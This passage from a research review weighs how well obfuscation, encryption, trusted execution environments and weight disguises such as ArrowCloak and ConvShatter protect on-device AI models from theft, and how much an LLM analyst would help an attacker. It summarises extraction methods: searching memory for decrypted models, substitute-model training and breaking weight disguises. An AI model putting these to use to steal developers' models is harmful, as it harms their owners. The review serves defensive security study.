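| Protection | What it mainly hides | Running time | Memory | Storage | What the tests in effect measured |
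|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Layer names, parameters and structure in the model file | About +1% | About +20% | +3.2 to +59.8 MB | Cost, and resilience to existing tools |
| DynaMO | The same, plus the numbers passed between operators | +4% desktop, +1% phone | +28% | Not reported | Cost, and resilience to one purpose-built tool |
| CustomDLCoder | The presence of a model | −22% desktop, −24% phone | −69% desktop, −36% phone | −44% on average | Cost, and stealth against a keyword search |

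Zhou and colleagues intend developers to obfuscate the generated C++ code with ordinary tools, but they did not test the strength or speed of the result. If a developer virtualized a whole program and it slowed down tenfold, as the 1997 estimate suggests, the average run would take almost 0.9 seconds instead of 89 milliseconds. Obfuscating less of the program would slow it down less, but would leave more of the operators recognisable.

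None of the three evaluations timed human readers or computed a standard complexity score, so none measured potency in its original sense. ModelObfuscator did compare the protected and original model structures as graphs, and their average similarity was 0.74 with 20 extra layers and 20 extra connections. But some of the unprotected models were already 0.99 similar to one another, so the comparison is a better measure of whether someone could match a model to a public one than of how hard the model is to understand.

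### An analyst that adapts

The tests of ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder used tools that do one job in a fixed way. An LLM analyst can read an error message, change its approach and write a new tool, and TFLite's public code was probably in its training data. The test results are therefore weak evidence of how long either protection would delay an LLM analyst.

No study in this line of research has directly tested what the measures predict for inference code when the analyst is an LLM. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of attacks and 44 of defences published up to December 2025, and describe none of the attacks as using an LLM analyst. Their review omits DnD, BTD, NeuroScope and NeuroDeX, so it may also have missed a suitable experiment. NeuroDeX comes closest, but in it GPT-4o answered narrow questions about unobfuscated code and did not direct the analysis.

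Predictions about LLM analysts and protected inference code must therefore be inferred from two findings. LLMs can identify operators in plain compiled models, and agents can analyse many ordinary protected programs. This evidence suggests that ModelObfuscator would give little protection against a strong agent. Its remaining defence was the manual effort of understanding the library, and the agents in SRE-Bench did comparable work on larger programs. The evidence against DynaMO is weaker because its disguise is mathematical, and an agent could not remove it just by recognising the code around it.

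Two features of inference code may also help an LLM avoid its usual mistakes. In CREBench, LLMs tended to mistake unfamiliar ciphers for famous ones. That tendency would do less harm with inference code, because most operators are well known. The analyst can also check its work layer by layer. NeuroDeX found some of its errors by comparing the values inside a recovered model with those in the running program.

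The prediction is least certain for heavy obfuscation inside the operators. In Li and colleagues' system, GPT-4o relied on readable decompiled code, and they thought obfuscation could make this part ineffective. Newer models have overcome flattening and mixed Boolean-arithmetic in small programs, but Elastic's heaviest combinations defeated Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer can accept the slowdown, similar combinations might protect a few unusual operators.

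### Finding the model in a real application

Real applications are harder to analyse than most test programs. NeuroDeX started from programs that contained little besides a single network of 10 to 229 operators. A commercial app surrounds its model with other code, so the analyst first has to find the model's code. Size alone may delay an attack more than some obfuscation does, as the costs in SRE-Bench suggested for ordinary programs.

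Field studies offer some support for this. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of more than 200,000 Android apps in which advanced methods of extracting models, such as reading them from memory, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. The survey still yielded about 16,500 models, and simply searching the app packages succeeded in 48.81% of cases.

An attacker may not need to understand the surrounding code either. Another tool in the review, DeMistify, finds the parts of an app needed to run its model and generates scripts that call them. It reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%), and Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that current encryption and code obfuscation are insufficient against it. DeMistify dates from 2024 and is automated without depending on an LLM analyst, so a large application was already a limited obstacle to an attacker who only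 wanted to use the model.

Size and unfamiliarity should give more protection when the secret is the developer's own pre-processing, because an analyst cannot look it up in a public list of operators. This code also usually takes much less computing time than the network, so a developer can obfuscate it more heavily without slowing inference much.

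## Do the measures say anything about protecting the weights?

The 1997 measures rate changes to a program's code. Weights are data that the code reads, and a developer can rearrange or disguise them without changing the code. Potency is then zero, whether or not the change stops a thief.

### Swapping two hidden units

A neural network's hidden units are intermediate values that one layer computes and the next layer uses. Take a network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units, *a* and *b*:

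*a* = max(0, 2*x*)

*b* = max(0, *x* − 1)

*y* = 3*a* + 5*b*

If *x* is 4, then *a* is 8, *b* is 3 and the output *y* is 39. The weights file for this network holds the first layer's multipliers (2, 1), its offsets (0, −1) and the second layer's multipliers (3, 5). Swapping the two units changes these to (1, 2), (−1, 0) and (5, 3). The hidden values become 3 and 8, and the output is 5 × 3 + 3 × 8, which is again 39. The output stays the same for every input because the network adds the same two products in a different order.

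Reordering the units in a layer of any size leaves the network's output unchanged, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,000 units is 2,568 digits long. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) derives the equivalent result for image networks, which pass whole channels of data between layers.

The swap does not change the operators, conditions or nesting of the program that runs the network, so all seven complexity scores from 1997 stay the same and the potency is zero. The swap does well on the other measures, even though a thief who copies the reordered file gets a network that works just as well. Its resilience is one-way, the highest rating, because nobody can work out the original order from the reordered file alone. Its cost is rated free because it adds no time or memory, and it is very stealthy because reordered weights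 look like any other weights. These ratings are inferred from the definitions, since Collberg and colleagues never rated a change to a model's weights.

### A thief needs a working copy

As with ordinary software, a thief who only wants a working copy of a model does not have to understand it. If the obfuscation preserves the model's behaviour and the app contains everything needed to run the model, the thief can copy the whole app. This includes apps protected by ModelObfuscator or DynaMO.

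Attackers who want the weights themselves, perhaps to train the model further, have more work to do. But all such obfuscation has a limit, according to *SoK*, a review of security for AI models on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The hidden structure and weights must still combine into the original function when the model runs, so an attacker can try to recover them from the running model.

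Encryption has a similar weakness when the app itself decrypts the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models at all, so anyone could take them from the downloaded app. Sun and colleagues counted only encryption as protection because, in their view, obfuscation may make a model harder to understand but does not stop an attacker from reusing it.

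The researchers then chose 82 apps that appeared to use encryption and tried a deliberately simple attack, searching memory for the decrypted model while the app ran. They got the model to run in 29 of the apps and extracted it from 18. The paper reports a 66% success rate, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. Many of the other apps required something the researchers lacked, such as a local bank account, so the test is little evidence of how well those apps protected their models.

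Extra layers of encryption did not help. One app encrypted its models twice, and another encrypted both the models and the code that ran them. In both cases, the models still ended up in memory in readable form.

According to Sun and colleagues, over 81% of the apps contained models that, once stolen, an attacker could run directly with standard inputs such as images and a common framework. One exception was a malware detector. Its developer had left the model unencrypted but encrypted its input, a list of more than a thousand features of the app under inspection. The researchers had to reverse engineer some code before they could use this model.

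Stealing a model could save a thief a great deal of money. At the time, an offline licence from Face++, a face-recognition company, cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. Sun and colleagues estimated that developing a model would cost about $772,000, nearly all of it in salaries. In Elastic's tests and SRE-Bench, attacks on ordinary programs cost at most a few hundred dollars per success.

These figures date from 2020, and newer surveys cover different kinds of models. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined models that Apple ships in its own operating systems, such as message filters and battery predictors, and found unencrypted weights in 368 of 1,137 model files (32%). That share is not directly comparable with the 41% of Android apps, because it counts files, including copies of the same model from different devices. Just over half of the exposed data,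 by volume, comes from files in which the researchers' samples contained only one repeated value, so some of it may not be meaningful weights. Apple may also see little reason to hide a small message filter.

Apple does not document the format of its compiled models, but Agyemang and colleagues built a converter that turned 155 of them into files that standard tools could load and run. In the 1997 terms, the format only added programmer effort.

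### Running the whole model in isolated hardware

If a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates the weights as intended, the machine's owner can use the model but not copy it, no matter how good they are at reverse engineering.

The main drawback has been speed. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports a slowdown of up to 50 times when the whole model runs inside a TEE, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports 112 times. These slowdowns arise largely because a TEE on the main processor cannot use the graphics processor (GPU) that normally does most of the computation.

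Newer designs give the isolated part access to an accelerator. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses TrustZone, the TEE in many Arm processors, to protect a language model on a phone, and lets the TEE use the phone's AI chip. According to Huang and colleagues, the system takes 5.2% to 28.3% longer than an unprotected model to produce the first token, and 1.3% to 4.9% longer to produce the rest. This slowdown is much smaller than the tenfold one that Collberg and colleagues estimated for virtualization.

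Most app developers cannot easily run their models in TEEs. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted system for doing so, which would have to support many model formats, frameworks and chips. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports that some of the newer hardware from Intel, AMD, Arm and Nvidia is not widely available, and some leaves the accelerator unprotected.

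TEEs can also leak secrets indirectly through side channels, such as timing or power use. *Amulet* (2025) cites HyperTheft, an attack that steals weights from TEE-protected networks through patterns in encrypted data. Zhang and colleagues left side channels out of their study, and Zheng and colleagues assumed a perfectly secure TEE. Their results show how well a model is protected if the hardware works as intended.

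### Splitting the model

To avoid the slowdown, many designs keep only part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU, where the attacker can read it. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the protected part. One protected the first layers, another the last layers, and a third randomly chosen layers in between. The fourth protected the largest weights, and the fifth protected the simple steps between the main layers and disguised the weights left outside the TEE.

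For each design, the researchers acted as the attacker and built a substitute model. They started from a public model and whatever the design left exposed, then trained the substitute on a small number of answers from the protected model. They measured its accuracy relative to that of a *black-box* attack, in which the attacker sees only the answers. A value of 1 means that the exposed weights gave the attacker no advantage.

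With no protection, the attack was 4.24 times as accurate as the black-box attack, and with the five designs it was still 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate. The designs therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the advantage an attacker gets from a fully exposed model. Training had spread private information throughout the network, so leaving almost any part outside the TEE revealed some of it.

Zhang and colleagues proposed splitting the model before training it. Their system, TEESlice, leaves a public model unchanged on the GPU and trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as keeping all of it in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier split designs and no loss of accuracy. The exposed weights don't need to be disguised because they were already public. TEESlice only suits developers who can build on a public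 model.

### Disguising the weights outside the TEE

Other designs send all the large layers to the GPU but disguise their weights first. Unlike swapping two hidden units, this disguise makes the exposed layers give wrong results, which the TEE then corrects. Copying the exposed layers is useless without the TEE, so a thief has to recover the original weights or something close to them.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why a strong disguise takes so much computation to undo. A developer could hide the weights very securely by adding a different random number to each one. But the TEE would then have to subtract the effect of those numbers, which takes as much work as the original calculation. If a layer connects 1,000 values to 1,000 others, the GPU does a million multiplications for each input,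 and the TEE would have to do another million to correct the result. Undoing a reordering takes no arithmetic, and undoing a separate rescaling of each output takes 1,000 divisions. Designers therefore prefer disguises that take little computation to undo, but these leave patterns in the weights.

Of the 1997 measures, cost applies most naturally here, since the TEE's extra work decides which disguises are practical. Potency is again no use, because the GPU runs the same multiplication code on disguised weights as on the originals. Potency can therefore reflect only the correction code in the TEE, which the attacker cannot see.

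*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight earlier ways of disguising weights, three of which only reordered them. It also introduced an attack that relies on companies usually training a private model from a public one, which leaves the two sets of weights similar. In tests on five disguises with language and image models, the attack was 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box attack, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection. The disguises removed only about 4% of the attacker's advantage over a black-box attack.

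The same paper introduced ArrowCloak, a disguise designed to resist this attack. With ArrowCloak, the attacker did only about 10% better than if the whole model had been in the TEE. It ran 2.83 times as fast as full isolation on an Intel processor, and took 46% longer than a split model without a disguise. The paper also argued that recovering the weights would require solving "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

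A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak using only the disguised weights and the public model. They recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order in every test. Their rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs and differed in accuracy by at most 1.59 percentage points. A heavier version of the disguise reduced agreement to 48% in one test, but it required more work from the TEE and still didn't hide the order.

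Beijie Liu and colleagues also found the hardness argument invalid. A security proof of this kind has to show that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. ArrowCloak's designers instead rewrote their scheme to resemble the hard problem. This does not rule out an easier attack, so in practice ArrowCloak was secure only until someone noticed the right pattern.

Later schemes reported better results than ArrowCloak. LoRO limited the attacker's accuracy to 0.94 times the black-box level and took 1.49 times as long to run as the baseline. MirageNet's disguise, ConvShatter, breaks the small grids of weights in image networks into pieces, adds decoys and reorders the result. The table shows Zheng and colleagues' reported results. Throughput is the number of images processed per second, relative to a TEE and GPU without the disguise.

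| Protection | Attacker's accuracy (black-box attack = 1) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60 | Not reported |
| Magnitude | 2.44 | Not reported |
| SOTER | 2.25 | Not reported |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 | Not reported |
| GroupCover | 1.14 | 56% |
| ConvShatter | 0.56 | 71% |

The protected image models were exactly as accurate as the originals. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and trained only on the model's answers would score 1. The lower score of 0.56 shows that the disguised weights misled this particular attack, but not that ConvShatter is safer than hiding the whole model, because the attacker could stop using those weights. Zheng and colleagues accept that attackers who adapt and collect many answers may still approach the black-box level. Their abstract also says that ConvShatter reduces overhead by 16% compared with similar schemes, but a note to fill in the actual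 value still follows that number, so it is weak evidence.

In September 2026, Hanyi Zhou and colleagues showed that ArrowCloak, LoRO and a third scheme, TSQP, shared a weakness, and extracted substitute models close to the originals. They proposed a stronger disguise that reduced the attacker's success to the black-box level on average, but they tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is secure in general. DynaMO's evaluation had the same gap.

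Some designs disguise very few weights. NNSplitter alters 0.002% of them and keeps the true values in trusted hardware. Huang and colleagues report that a stolen copy is then only 10% accurate. But Zheng and colleagues point to later research in which the altered weights stood out from the rest, so an attacker could retrain just those. NNSplitter therefore lacks stealth, one of the 1998 measures, and this may be the clearest case of an old measure identifying a weakness in protected weights. Measuring stealth here requires a detector that examines the statistics of the weights, because one that examines code would find nothing unusual.

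The attacks on disguised weights also fit the definition of resilience, at least loosely. The attack by Beijie Liu and colleagues runs in polynomial time, which puts deobfuscator effort in the easier column of the 1997 matrix. But the matrix has no row for changes to weights, because its rows describe how much of the code a transformation affects.

Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *SLIM* (2026). They argue that strongly secure disguises are slow and fast ones are insecure, and they offer their own system as a solution.

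### What a perfect obfuscator could do

A developer with a perfect obfuscator would not need special hardware to hide the weights. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined what such a tool would have to achieve in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001). An obfuscated program should be a *virtual black box*, which means that anything an attacker can efficiently learn from its code must also be learnable from its inputs and outputs alone.

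To prove that no obfuscator can do this for every program, Barak and colleagues constructed programs with a special property. An attacker who has the code of any working version of such a program, however scrambled, can efficiently reconstruct the original code, but an attacker who can only run the program and see its outputs cannot.

The theorem shows only that some programs are impossible to obfuscate in this sense. It does not establish whether any real AI model is one of them, and it does not cover protections that only aim to delay an attacker.

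The result does, however, cover obfuscators that preserve a program's behaviour only approximately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it also applies to some very simple circuits whose gates add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Artificial neurons do something similar, so a developer cannot assume that neural networks as a class are exempt from the theorem. This is an inference from the type of circuit, since the proof does not involve trained models.

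Even with a virtual black box, a thief who could not read the weights could copy the whole program and run it in another product. Preventing this requires the program to depend on something the thief cannot copy, such as a key in a trusted execution environment or a service on the developer's server.

Perfect obfuscation would also not prevent imitation, in which a rival trains a new model on the original's answers. An obfuscating transformation must preserve the program's behaviour, so the answers stay the same and the imitator learns just as much from them, whatever the transformation's potency or resilience.

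Imitating a model is usually harder than copying its weights. Zhang and colleagues say that imitation typically takes tens of thousands of queries and produces a less accurate model, whereas an attacker who can read the weights needs few queries or none. Developers can make imitation harder by returning less information in each answer. The researchers found that all 24 popular Android apps they checked returned only a label, such as the name of an object, without the model's confidence in it.

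*Game of Arrows* explicitly excludes imitation from the attacks that weight disguises should prevent, because attackers can also imitate a model that runs on its owner's server. But on a server, the owner can count queries and block suspicious users. If the model runs offline on the attacker's device, the app or the TEE has to enforce any query limit, and the attacker may be able to remove a limit in the app.

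### Where an LLM analyst makes a difference

None of these studies of protected weights reports a test with an LLM as the analyst. How much an LLM would help depends mainly on what the protection relies on. The table is inferred from the results above and from the tests of LLMs on ordinary programs.

| Protection | What the thief has to overcome | Likely help from an LLM analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted model file | Almost nothing | Little, because copying is already easy |
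| Encryption, with decryption in the app | Finding the model in memory or reproducing the decryption | Large |
| Secret input format or pre-processing | Understanding unfamiliar code | Large |
| Disguised weights with a TEE | Finding a pattern in the weights | Uncertain, possibly large |
| Whole model in a TEE | The hardware's isolation | Small, unless there is a flaw to find |
| Encrypted computation | A mathematical problem believed to be hard | Very small |
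| Limits on imitation | The number of answers and the cost of training | Small |

The change is clearest for models that an app decrypts itself. Sun and colleagues' fixed tool failed on 11 of the 29 models that they got to run. Huang and colleagues also consider model theft far from trivial when developers use their own encryption and frameworks. This variety defeats a fixed tool, but an agent may be able to write a new one that works. In tests on ordinary programs by Nishizaka and colleagues and by Quarkslab, agents already took similar steps to reach hidden code and strings.

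An LLM could also help with the work that remains after someone steals the weights. Recovering the malware detector's secret list of features required understanding code, which strong agents have done in much larger programs. They could probably recover a developer's pre-processing in the same way.

It is harder to judge how much LLMs would help an attacker recover disguised weights. Reading code faster does not reveal a pattern in a large table of numbers, and the people who broke ArrowCloak needed mathematical insight. LLMs that are good at mathematics might find such weaknesses sooner than the year it took with ArrowCloak, and could also help designers find them before releasing a scheme. Once a paper describes an attack, an agent could plausibly turn it into working software without much expert help.

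The protection from homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, depends least on the analyst's skill. If the key is secret and the method is sound, understanding the program does not reveal the weights. But *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes it as often too slow for language models that have to respond quickly. The result is also encrypted, so a server or a TEE has to hold the key and decrypt it.

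A TEE protects the weights from a skilled reader only as long as its hardware and software work correctly. An LLM cannot read isolated memory just by being better at analysing code, but it may find a bug in the software that runs inside the TEE or passes data to it.
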